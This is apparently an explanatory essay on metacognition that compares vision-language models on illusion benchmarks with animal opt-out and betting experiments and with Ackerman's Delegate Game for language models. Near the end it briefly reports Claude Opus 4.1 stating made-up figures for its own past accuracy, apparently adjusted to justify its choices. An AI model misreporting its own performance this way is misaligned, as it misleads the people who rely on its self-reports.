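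Eight models answered questions such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" For the real illusions, Ullman accepted either the human mistake or a statement that the picture was an illusion, but for the look-alikes and controls he accepted only the true answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, the three models that best recognised the real illusions, also described most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they described all or nearly all of the look-alikes that way. They sometimes reported an illusion even in the controls, which Ullman had included only to check basic ability. The other five models did poorly throughout, so their results are hard to interpret.

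Ullman acknowledges that people familiar with illusions might make the same mistake at a glance, but they would notice it on a closer look. He suggests that the models matched each picture to similar ones in their training data. If so, their correct answers to the original illusions may also have come from this matching, and so be weak evidence of how the models process lengths and colours. Ullman recorded only the models' answers, so we can't tell whether they were less sure when they mistook a picture of an ordinary duck for an illusion.

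### VI-Probe: changing the fact but not the figure

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* carries the look-alike idea much further. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a battery called VI-Probe from 27 classic illusions, 11 of size, seven of colour and nine of orientation. Each comes in several versions:

- the original, such as equal lines with fins;
- an altered version, in which the lines really are unequal, at ten strengths;
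- controls, which are the same pictures without the misleading part, such as the fins;
- versions with visual hints, such as alignment marks or a measuring grid.

The researchers asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether the lines are the same length and whether they are different lengths. The scores below count a question as correct only if the model answered both forms correctly.

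| | Original, with illusion | Altered, with illusion | Original, control | Altered, control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

GPT-5's scores in the first two columns are close to what a fixed answer would produce. For 25 of the 27 illusions, the right answer about the original is the regular one, such as equal, the same colour, straight, parallel or aligned. If every illusion counted equally, a system that always gave the regular answer would score 93% on the originals and 7% on the altered versions. But GPT-5 got about half of the altered controls right, so it didn't give the same answer regardless of the picture. The misleading part made it much more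 likely to give the familiar answer.

Averaging the first two columns hides these differences. GPT-5 scores 92% and 4%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 46% and 51%, but both average 48%.

Sun and colleagues summarise each row with a ratio R, which compares the loss of accuracy with the illusion to the loss without it. For GPT-5,

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97

They interpret values of R well above 1 as memory overriding what the model sees, values near 1 as a contest between the two, and values below 1 as a limit in visual processing. R alone isn't enough to support these interpretations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both have low values, but they got 62% and 11% of the altered controls right, respectively. The graded results are also odd, because GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger, even though a stronger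 alteration should be easier to see.

The visual hints raised most models' scores on the original size illusions and lowered all but two models' scores on the altered ones. With hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 60% to 64% on the originals and fell from 41% to 23% on the altered pictures. Sun and colleagues conclude that the hints reinforced the memorised answer. A person would presumably have used a measuring grid to compare the lines.

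An instruction to rely only on direct visual perception had a larger effect. GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 14% on the original size illusions and rose from 2% to 66% on the altered ones. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. That may be right, but the fall on the originals also needs explaining. With the fins removed, GPT-5 still got 100% of the equal pairs right under the same instruction, so it hadn't simply switched to answering "unequal". Its answers to the originals had become more like those of a person fooled by the illusion. It may also have taken the instruction as a request to say how the lines look, in which case some of the answers marked wrong were accurate descriptions of their appearance.

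VI-Probe's prompt requests an explanation and then a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, but doesn't ask the model how confident it is. However, the opposite questions measure consistency. On 92% of a wider set of the pictures, GPT-5 gave opposite answers to opposite questions, but both answers were right on only 61%, so it was consistently wrong on nearly a third. A developer who took consistency across wordings as a sign of certainty would have trusted those wrong answers.

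### VIA-Bench: an option for doubt that never scores

The second battery is wider and less controlled. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,004 multiple-choice questions in six categories for *Seeing Is Believing?*. Five categories cover illusions (colour, motion, Gestalt, geometric and spatial, and general), and the sixth covers anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. Gestalt questions mostly ask for the odd one out in a repetitive pattern. People averaged 93.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.2%.

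These are some of the results. The overall column averages the scores from fixed rules and from a second language model. The other columns use only the second model's scores.

| | Overall | Anomalies | Colour | Motion | Geometric and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 87% | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 44% | 57% | 99% | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 | 60% | 22% | 52% | 91% | 92% |
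| GPT-5 (chat version) | 35% | 2% | 8% | 47% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no image | 40% | 3% | 26% | 88% | 61% |
| Random choice | 29% | 28% | 28% | 33% | 30% |

The row for GPT-4 Turbo comes from a test without the pictures. The model still got 88% of the motion questions right, probably because a typical question is whether the image is moving or pulsing, and a still image never is. High motion scores are therefore weak evidence of visual ability. Scores also depend on the marking method. The same motion answers from Gemini 3 Pro scored 70% under the fixed rules and 99% when the second model judged them.

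Hou and colleagues included a "Not Sure" option in every question to gauge uncertainty and overconfidence. It is never the right answer, and the benchmark's accuracy score counts it as a mistake. GPT-5 scored 2% on the anomalies, far below the 28% expected by chance, so guessing doesn't explain the result. The model may have answered five fingers every time, which would be badly overconfident, or it may have often chosen "Not Sure", which would express doubt about pictures it couldn't make out. The accuracy score is the same in both cases, and the questions don't ask for a probability that could distinguish them.

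The models did express doubt in their written reasoning. Hou and colleagues found phrases such as "I'm a bit uncertain" and long runs of "wait" and "but", often after a model had correctly described the picture and then rejected its own description. In one example, a colour-blindness plate came with the options 25, 9, 52 and "Not Sure". InternVL, an open model, made a series of doubtful guesses and chose "Not Sure". Qwen3-VL chose 25, partly on the grounds that such plates often show 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro described tracing the dots and wrote that they clearly formed 29, which wasn't an option.

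Telling a model to reason step by step made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy went from 55.0% to 54.9% with a general instruction and to 54.3% with detailed guidance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on motion illusions rose from 79% to 94%, but Hou and colleagues found that it had reasoned from the fact that still images don't move. In their analysis, most errors began when a model misread the picture, and its later reasoning justified the misreading.

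The models in both batteries date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well score higher. Their training data may also have included these pictures or discussions of them.

### Pictures with two readings

The duck-rabbit drawing is a different kind of illusion because neither reading is a mistake. A viewer sees a duck or a rabbit, but not both at once. A well-informed observer can be certain that the drawing can be read either way, and also certain that they are seeing a duck at this moment. A confidence of 95% in "duck" is therefore hard to score unless the question specifies whether it is about the drawing or about what the observer currently sees.

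Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, measured models' internal confidence in the two readings of bistable images, without asking the models how sure they were. They gave 12 models 29 of these images and calculated the probability each model assigned to two competing labels, such as "a vase" and "two faces", rescaled to sum to one. The probabilities were rarely near 50–50, and most models gave one reading a clearly higher probability.

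The researchers then varied the brightness, tint, rotation and resolution of each picture in 121 ways. Rotation shifted some preferences, but the other changes mostly had little effect. Most models kept similar preferences even when a tint or brightness change reduced the picture to a single flat colour. Those preferences can only come from the labels and the models' general expectations, because the illusion is no longer visible.

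Changing the labels could affect the probabilities more than changing the picture. One drawing can be seen as either a grimacing face or a beggar. When the researchers replaced the labels with synonyms, including "panhandler" for the beggar, the average probability of the face rose from 26% to 94%. That 94% largely reflects how common a word is, rather than confidence in what the picture shows.

The models also differed from people. In an earlier experiment, 70 people viewed eight versions of the vase-or-faces picture, favouring the faces in two versions and the vase in two others. The models favoured the faces in the first two, but never shared the human preference for the vase in the other two. For the other pictures, Panagopoulou and colleagues compared the models with just three people, too few to establish what people usually see first.

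A later study, *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026), looked inside a model for the point where it settles on one reading. It first collected 3,320 captions for 83 pictures, using either a neutral prompt or one that forced a choice. It then examined the image encoder of LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open model, with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then look for features linked to ducks and features linked to rabbits.

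Features for both readings were active together in 50 of the 69 pictures that allowed the comparison, including all 12 duck-rabbits, but the model tended to caption the duck-rabbits as one animal. When the researchers strengthened the rabbit features, 33% of the captions switched to a rabbit. The same method never switched the caption for drawings that can be seen as either a young or an old woman, although both readings were usually present in the encoder for these as well. The study concludes that the model settles on one reading after the image encoder has processed the picture.

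This resembles the result from the food photographs, where token probabilities often reflected errors that stated confidence did not. But active features for both a duck and a rabbit do not by themselves represent doubt. An encoder could register the parts of the drawing that fit each animal without anything in the model computing that the drawing is ambiguous. The study used captions and internal features, and future work could compare stated confidence with those features on the same pictures.

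### Yampolskiy's test for experience

Before any of these batteries existed, Yampolskiy (2017), in *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, proposed illusions as a test of whether a machine has experiences at all. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what red looks like.

The tester picks an illusion that the subject has never seen and cannot easily look up, ideally a newly made one, and asks a multiple-choice question about the experience. For example, the tester might ask how many black dots the subject sees in a grid where people see dots that aren't there. The subject passes by choosing what people report. It could pass by luck, so the tester repeats the test with new illusions. With four options each time, a guesser would pass five in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. Failing doesn't show that a subject has no experiences, since its experiences might be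 unlike ours.

If a subject passes the test, Yampolskiy infers that it has had an experience, because he thinks the answer can only come from the experience. He also cites neural networks that show the Müller-Lyer effect without being designed to, and concludes that even simple AI systems of 2017 were conscious in a rudimentary way.

One objection is that a system could predict what people would see without seeing anything itself. Yampolskiy considers this and replies that if the system runs an internal model of a human, and the model generates experiences, then the whole system has them. This reply depends on both conditions. A detailed simulation of a human visual system might have experiences, though that is disputed. But a system could also predict the human answer without simulating anybody, by measuring both lines, looking up how much fins usually distort apparent length, and adding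 the two numbers.

Repeating the test doesn't help with this objection. Suppose that a subject with experiences and a good predictor would each give the human answer 95% of the time. Ten passes in a row then favour experience over guessing by

(0.95 / 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 630,000 to 1

but favour experience over prediction by (0.95 / 0.95)¹⁰, which is 1 to 1. A thousand more passes would leave that second ratio where it is. New illusions would defeat a system that had only memorised old ones, but not one that had learned the principles behind them.

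VI-Probe's results also show how unstable the verdict could be. On size illusions, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 94% of the original controls right but only 20% of the same pictures with the misleading part restored. A person would answer in roughly the same way, so the model would do well on Yampolskiy's scoring. GPT-5 got 98% of the illusion pictures right, so it would fail, but it would mostly pass when prompted to rely on direct perception. Yampolskiy would exclude these illusions because they are famous. Still, a sentence in a prompt seems more likely to change how a model interprets a question than whether it has experiences.

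The subject also gives no confidence rating in this test, so the only confidence involved is the tester's, which grows with each pass. A subject could pass without monitoring its own perception, which some theories of consciousness connect with experience.

### A Müller-Lyer test with confidence

VI-Probe has four kinds of picture, with equal or unequal lines, each shown with or without fins. These could be used to measure whether a model's confidence responds to an illusion if the prompt also asked for a probability. The prompt could read, "Are the two lines equal in length? Answer yes or no, and give the probability that your answer is right."

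When unequal lines have fins, the longer line should have the pair that makes it look shorter, and the difference in length should be just large enough for the two lines to look equal to most people. The fins then mislead viewers whether the lines are equal or unequal. The test should also borrow from Ullman and include finned lines whose lengths differ too much for any fins to disguise the difference.

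The following table uses invented numbers to show how four kinds of system might answer. In each cell, the first number is the share of right answers and the second is the average stated confidence.

| Picture | Fooled | Recites the textbook | Recites with caution | Monitors its perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, no fins | 95% / 95% | 95% / 95% | 95% / 95% | 95% / 95% |
| Slightly unequal, no fins | 95% / 95% | 95% / 95% | 95% / 95% | 95% / 95% |
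| Equal, fins | 5% / 95% | 95% / 95% | 95% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| Slightly unequal, fins | 5% / 95% | 5% / 95% | 5% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| Very unequal, fins | 95% / 95% | 5% / 95% | 5% / 60% | 95% / 95% |

The fooled system judges the lines by their apparent length and reports the same confidence with fins as without. The system that repeats the textbook answer recognises the figure and answers "equal" whatever the lengths. Its accuracy is high on the classic figure and its confidence matches, so a test that used only famous originals would rank it first and miss the errors it makes when the lines really differ.

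A model may also have learned from text that this figure is deceptive, and so lower its confidence whenever it sees fins. Over the third and fourth rows together, such a system is right 50% of the time and states 60% confidence, so its calibration looks fairly good. In the last row, one line is obviously longer, but the system's confidence stays at 60% because it responds to the type of figure and not to the evidence about length. The monitoring system, by contrast, is uncertain only when the fins could have changed its answer.

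Confidence should also vary within a row. If the monitoring system gives 75% to some of the finned pairs and 55% to others, it should be right more often on the first group. AUROC2, calculated separately for each row, measures this. It needs both right and wrong answers, so researchers would first have to find the difference in length at which each model starts to make mistakes. Swapping the positions of the lines, rotating the figure and using less familiar shapes in place of the fins would make it harder for a model to answer from memory.

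GPT-5's accuracy in VI-Probe partly resembles the second column. On size illusions, it got 100% of the equal pairs right without the misleading part and 98% with it, but its accuracy on unequal pairs fell from 60% without the misleading part to 2% with it. These results don't show how sure it was. If it stated 95% confidence on the unequal pairs with the misleading part, it would be reciting without any sign of doubt. If it stated 60%, the cautious pattern would fit better, and only the obviously unequal pairs could show whether the caution came from looking at the lines.

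Whether the two lines look equal would be worth asking as a separate question, but the answers are harder to score. People's answers provide a standard for how the figure looks to people, and a model can learn that from a textbook. Measuring the lines can't show how they look to the model, if they look like anything to it. People should take the whole test too, because a person who has never seen the figure might well produce the numbers in the first column.

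## How do animals that cannot speak show uncertainty?

The tests described so far require a system to read a question and usually to state a number, which animals cannot do. Psychologists instead give an animal a useful option for when it is unsure, such as skipping a trial or taking another look, and check whether it chooses that option mainly when it would otherwise make a mistake. Researchers have since adapted some of these tests for language models.

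Most experiments with animals use one of four designs:

| Test | What the animal can do | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declining (the opt-out test) | Skip a trial, often for a small safe reward | It skips hard trials more often, and is more accurate on trials it accepts than on trials it has to take |
| Seeking information | Look before choosing | It looks more often when it has not seen where the food went |
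| Betting | Stake more or less on an answer, before or after giving it | It stakes more on answers that are right |
| Moving | Go to the place where food arrives before any feedback | It goes there more often after right answers |

The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) sets out four conditions that a convincing demonstration of metacognition should meet. The animal must perform a task that researchers can score, and its accuracy must vary. It must also have a second behaviour that regulates the first, such as skipping a trial, and this must improve its results.

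### When declining pays

How often an animal should decline depends on the payoffs as well as on its doubt. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses c, and declining gains nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

on average. This is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the animal should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 75%. At 90%, answering gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. At 60%, it loses 0.6, since 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

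If c is below 1, the threshold is below 50%. A blind guess in a two-way choice is right half the time, so an animal that never declines may be choosing well. Many experiments have no penalty and instead give a reward of 1 for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a safe reward s for declining. Answering then earns more on average if p > s.

An animal benefits from judging its chances of success only if they vary between tasks. Suppose declining a task earns 1 point, success earns 2 and failure earns 0, and that half of all tasks offer a 90% chance of success and half offer 10%. An animal that always tries averages 1 point, and so does one that always declines. An animal that can tell the two kinds of task apart can try the easy ones, averaging 1.8, and decline the hard ones for 1 point each, which gives it an overall average of 1.4. If every task offered a 50% chance, all three animals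 would average 1.

*When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) simulated the evolution of animals that faced this choice 100 times in their lives. Each inherited a bias towards trying or declining and an ability to estimate its own chances. The ability carried a fitness penalty, but it evolved when the chance of success varied a lot, most strongly when tasks were usually too hard but the reward for success was three or four times the safe reward. When tasks were reliably easy or reliably hard, a fixed habit of trying or declining did as well without the penalty.

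### Skipping hard trials

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (Allritz, McEwen and Call, 2021) describes a founding experiment that J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin learned to press one paddle for high tones and another for low tones. It could also press a third paddle to swap the trial for an easier one, and did so more often the closer a tone was to the boundary between high and low. On some trials the dolphin wavered between the first two paddles, often just before it pressed the third. In a later experiment, a rhesus monkey called Murph used a joystick to sort patterns into sparse and dense, and the joystick wavered more on the trials he went on to skip.

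The dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle for a certain band of tones, without any sense of how sure it was. *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) made this explanation less likely by testing memory, because nothing on the screen distinguishes a picture that a monkey remembers from one it has forgotten. Two monkeys each saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. On two thirds of the trials, they could decline the test before seeing it and get a less preferred food, and on the other third they had to take it.

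The forced trials show how accurate the monkeys would be without a choice. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four. It will get 70% of forced tests right. If it declines 40% of tests at random, it will still get 70% of the others right, but if it declines only the tests where it has forgotten the picture, it will get all the others right. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the forced ones. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an Arctic fox, reports that with longer delays the monkeys remembered less and declined more tests but stayed accurate on the ones they accepted. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys showed the same advantage on chosen tests when they had to recall which of two pictures had come first.

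Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, gave rats a similar choice about sounds. According to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*, short sounds lasted 2 to 3.6 seconds and long ones 4.4 to 8 seconds. After hearing a sound, a rat could take a test on its length or decline the test for a small food reward. A right answer earned a large reward and a wrong one earned nothing. The rats declined more often when the length was hard to judge, as with a sound of 4.4 seconds. According to National Geographic's *Rats check their own knowledge before taking a test*, they were also much more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

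### Looking before choosing

Call and Carpenter introduced a test that needs almost no training. An experimenter puts food in one of several opaque tubes, either in view of the animal or behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before it picks one. According to Subias and colleagues, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas look more often when they have not seen where the food went.

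An ape that looks into tubes before choosing one might simply be searching until it sees food. To test this, researchers made looking take more effort. The apes then looked less often when they already knew where the food was, but still looked in most cases when they did not. Some apes also looked less if the experimenter shook the correct tube so that the food rattled. The rule that apes search until they see food predicts neither result.

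Capuchin monkeys did worse. In one study they looked into transparent tubes, where they could already see the food, and into bent opaque ones, where looking could not help. When looking became harder, they looked less often whether or not they knew where the food was. Lemurs showed no sign of the ability in the one study that tested them, though looking may have taken too little effort to be worth avoiding.

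The evidence on rats is mixed. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them far more often when a task required information found there than when it did not. But the four rats in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* did not seek information when it would have helped.

### Betting on an answer

Researchers can have an animal bet on its answer after giving it, so that the bet cannot be a way of avoiding the question. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, rhesus monkeys saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, but before learning whether it was the right one, a monkey chose between two icons. One brought a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the other brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after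 right answers than after wrong ones. In a later experiment by Morgan and colleagues, monkeys also bet sensibly before taking the test.

An animal can also bet by waiting, giving up time for a reward that will come only if it was right. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* measured the confidence of four macaques by how much time they wagered, and calculated their metacognitive efficiency as the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. The ratio was above zero for all four in both a memory task and a perceptual one, which means only that the wagers carried some information about accuracy.

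Chimpanzees have shown confidence by how soon they went to collect a reward. Beran and colleagues had them match pictures on a computer, while food for right answers arrived somewhere else. To get there in time to collect the food, a chimpanzee had to set off before it knew whether it was right. The chimpanzees set off early more often after right answers than after wrong ones, and children aged three to five did the same in a similar experiment. Capuchins also passed this test, though their movements matched their accuracy less closely.

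### Seven jays and a safe cup

Results from birds have been inconsistent. Pigeons failed several early tests, and large-billed crows could judge an answer after giving it but not before. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, tested jays, which are related to crows and have to remember where they hid their food.

An experimenter put a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled them, with one move on easy trials and three or four on hard ones. A blue cup always held the jay's second favourite food. The jay could lift only one cup. Each of the seven birds completed 88 trials, half of them easy.

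| | Chose the safe cup, easy trials | Chose the safe cup, hard trials | Right when it chose a red cup, hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Dolcinea | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Jaylo, Dolcinea and Poe chose the safe cup on significantly more than half of the hard trials, and when they chose a red cup, they were right more often than chance. Loconsole and colleagues take this as strong evidence that at least these three monitor their uncertainty. They suggest that boldness or self-control, rather than a lack of ability, could explain the other four animals' results.

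Another possible explanation for the difference is how much each jay valued the two foods. A jay that has lost track of the food still has a 50% chance of finding its favourite, so the safe cup is the better choice only if the second food is worth more than half as much to it. A bird that much prefers waxworms to cheese should guess. Poe chose its favourite only about 67% of the time before the test, so it gave up little by taking the safe cup, although Jaylo and Dolcinea had much stronger preferences.

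The study also had no forced trials, because the blue cup was always available. Loconsole and colleagues argue that a bird that simply chose blue after many moves would have been right only half the time when it chose a red cup. But a bird that could follow the cups on most hard trials could choose blue at random on three quarters of them and still usually be right on the rest. Only forced trials could show whether Jaylo and Dolcinea would have done worse on the trials they declined. Their high accuracy was also measured on only 11 and 12 hard trials, respectively.

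### Simpler explanations

An animal could produce many of these patterns without judging its own knowledge. Critics' main explanation is learned association. A rat that often fails after sounds of about four seconds could learn to decline the test after such sounds, just as it learns any other response that brings food.

Under signal detection theory, such a rule could also raise accuracy on the accepted tests. Suppose a rat has a d′ of 1 for telling long sounds from short ones, and so gets 69% of forced tests right. If it declines whenever a sound seems to fall within half a standard deviation of the boundary, it will decline 34% of the tests and get 76% of the others right. To follow this rule, the rat needs to represent how long the sound seemed, but not its own chances of being right. Crystal and Foote (2009) themselves later concluded, in *Metacognition in Animals*, that low-level mechanisms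 were enough to explain the data from existing methods.

Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) disagreed in *Animal Metacognition*, arguing that association explains some important results poorly. In some experiments with monkeys, researchers gave the rewards and penalties for several trials together at the end, so that the monkeys could not easily link declining with the outcome of a particular trial. Other researchers changed the task, because an animal that had learned only to decline certain pictures or sounds should not know when to decline new ones. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that monkeys kept declining appropriately across several such changes. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple association cannot fully explain the results from primates. The evidence for rats and birds comes from experiments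 with fewer controls.

Response competition could also explain why an animal declines a test. If the option to decline appears alongside the possible answers, an animal that doesn't remember the right one may not be drawn strongly to any of them and may press "decline" by default. Asking for the decision before the test appears, as Hampton did, or for a bet afterwards removes this competition. In two experiments, orangutans and gorillas had to remember which cup hid two grapes, and they tended to take a safe single grape when they lacked information. But when they had to decide before the test, only one animal in each experiment still did so appropriately. Monkeys did better in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, a 2025 study in which six monkeys judged their memory accurately both before and during the test.

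Researchers can also check for response competition by offering better food. If looking and grabbing compete, better food should make an animal grab a tube sooner and look less. In one study, apes looked more when the food was better, even when they knew where it was. Subias and colleagues caution that apes may simply enjoy looking at good food.

An animal might also judge its uncertainty from external cues, such as a long delay or its own hesitation. Washburn and colleagues ruled out cues on the screen for one monkey by disrupting its memory with magnetic pulses to the brain. The monkey still declined tests appropriately, although someone watching the screen could not have told which memories the pulses had disrupted.

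Hesitation is harder to rule out as a cue, because the animal produces it. Allritz and colleagues taught three chimpanzees the order of five pictures, then showed them two of the pictures at a time. The chimpanzees' hands wavered more when the pair was objectively harder to put in order, even though they nearly always chose correctly. A chimpanzee could learn to skip a trial whenever its hand wavers, and Hampton does not count a response to such a publicly visible cue as metacognition.

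But people use these cues too. Allritz and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,089 people in which those who took longer to answer tended to report lower confidence, with an average correlation of −0.24. A standard that excludes every such cue would also exclude some of what psychologists call metacognition in people.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers and his co-authors suggest that an animal may weigh the risk of a choice, or feel anxious or curious, and respond to that feeling without representing its own ignorance. This explanation is harder to test, because an animal that becomes anxious when its memory is weak will decline the same trials as one that judges its memory to be weak. None of the controls described above separates the two.

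When researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex in macaques, the animals answered as accurately as before but made worse bets. Betting must therefore depend on something beyond the process that produces the answer, though that something could still be a feeling of anxiety.

### When a clear picture misleads

In *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys*, Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017) looked for mistakes in monkeys' confidence. The monkeys had to remember pictures with high or low contrast and bet on whether they had remembered correctly. They bet more on the high-contrast pictures, although they remembered them no better.

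People make similar mistakes. They expect to remember words in large type better than words in small type, even when the size makes no difference. *Knowing Ourselves Together* describes an experiment on eyewitness memory in which brighter photographs of faces made people more confident but less accurate.

Contrast affected the monkeys' bets even though they remembered both kinds of picture equally well, which suggests that the bets were not a direct reading of memory strength. A simple account based on reward does not fit either, because high-contrast pictures had not earned the monkeys more right answers in the task. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A similar basis for judging confidence in monkeys and humans*, propose that monkeys, like people, partly infer how well they will remember something from how easy it is to see. This shortcut is reliable only when clear pictures really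 are easier to remember. The researchers note that people often rely on such shortcuts too, so using them does not set monkeys apart.

A recent attempt to extend the finding failed. Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, had macaques and capuchins bet on their memory for large and small pictures. In the last phase, some pictures were colourful clip art and others were similar red shapes. The monkeys picked the right clip art 76% of the time and the right red shape only 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet 12 of the 15 monkeys bet high on at least 90% of all trials, and two nearly always bet low. The remaining monkey, a capuchin called Nala, bet high on 37% to 48% of trials when she bet straight after seeing the picture, and on about 99% when she bet ten seconds later.

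Beran and Friedlein suggest that betting while holding a picture in memory was too demanding. The payoffs may also have encouraged high bets. A high bet brought two more pellets than a low bet for a right answer, and 20 more seconds of waiting for a wrong one. Even with red shapes, always betting high is the better strategy if those 20 seconds matter less to a monkey than about 0.8 of a pellet. Because the bets varied so little, the experiment could hardly have detected an illusion, so it does not refute the earlier result. It does show that monkeys who can learn a memory task may not use bets to report how well they remember.

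### Being uncertain and knowing it

The psychologist Josef Perner argues that a monkey may not know it is uncertain even if it declines exactly the tests it would have failed and researchers have ruled out association, competition and external cues as explanations. Uncertainty can affect behaviour directly, so an animal could skip the same tests whether or not it has the further state of knowing that it is uncertain.

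Many researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of metacognition. Procedural metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking through feelings such as doubt or familiarity, without needing the concept of doubt. Declarative metacognition means attributing a mental state to oneself, as when a person thinks "I don't remember that picture". It uses the same concepts that people use to attribute beliefs and ignorance to others.

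Subias and colleagues find that most macaques tested so far behave in ways that fit procedural metacognition. In the brain experiments, macaques could still answer correctly but bet as if they did not know, which suggests that knowing something and judging that one knows it are partly separate in macaques. None of the designs in the opening table requires declarative metacognition. Carruthers and Ritchie question whether the procedural kind should be called metacognition, since they think it need not involve thinking about thinking. More trials with tubes or paddles will not settle that part of the dispute, because it is about what to call the ability.

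An experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues comes closer to the declarative kind, because it tests whether an animal will question a choice it has already made. Chimpanzees and children chose between two boxes and then saw the contents through lenses that made the smaller reward look bigger. Chimpanzees and five-year-olds checked the boxes from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. In a second version, a partner who had seen the contents pointed to the other box. Children of both ages now checked, while the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. They may not have thought the partner knew something they did not, or they may have paid little attention to pointing.

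## What changes when language models take the animals' tests?

Psychologists designed opt-out tests for subjects that cannot describe their doubt. Researchers have borrowed the tests for language models, which describe doubt fluently, because those descriptions are hard to trust. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, notes that a model's training text contains a vast amount of human introspection, so a model can produce a convincing report of its inner states by matching the conversation to similar passages. Ackerman ignored what models said about their uncertainty and measured whether they could use that uncertainty to win a game.

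### A teammate in place of the safe reward

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt first shows 50 other questions and whether the teammate got each one right. Delegating is equivalent to an animal choosing the safe reward. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 60%.

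Ackerman tested 17 models from six companies, released between early 2024 and August 2025. The newest were Claude Opus 4.1 and a version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering. The test used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer form. Each model first attempted all the questions without a teammate, which showed what it could answer.

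A model could do well by delegating every question that looks difficult, regardless of its own internal state. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as the question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models with available token probabilities, the controls also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

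After Ackerman controlled for features of the questions, many models still delegated more often on questions they had got wrong in the first test. The correlation never exceeded about 0.3, so whether a model could answer a question explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in its choices. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions, though newer ones generally did better. Correctness is only a rough measure of confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong. When Ackerman instead used the spread of the model's token probabilities over the options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

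Some models also played badly for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. A few hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models answered too often in 15 of 16 comparisons, whereas Grok 3 delegated too often. It once delegated to a teammate who had got 5 of 50 questions right, even though it named the answer it would have given, which matched its answer in the first test. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

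When the prompt allowed explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 volunteered some. Before delegating one question, it claimed that 22% of its 50 answers were right, and before answering another it claimed 64%, though nobody had told it its score. Ackerman suspects that it adjusted these figures to fit its decisions.

An animal may decline simply because no answer attracts it strongly. Something similar could happen in a model if the "delegate" token competes with the answer tokens. Ackerman tested this by having selected models first choose only whether to answer or delegate, then showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

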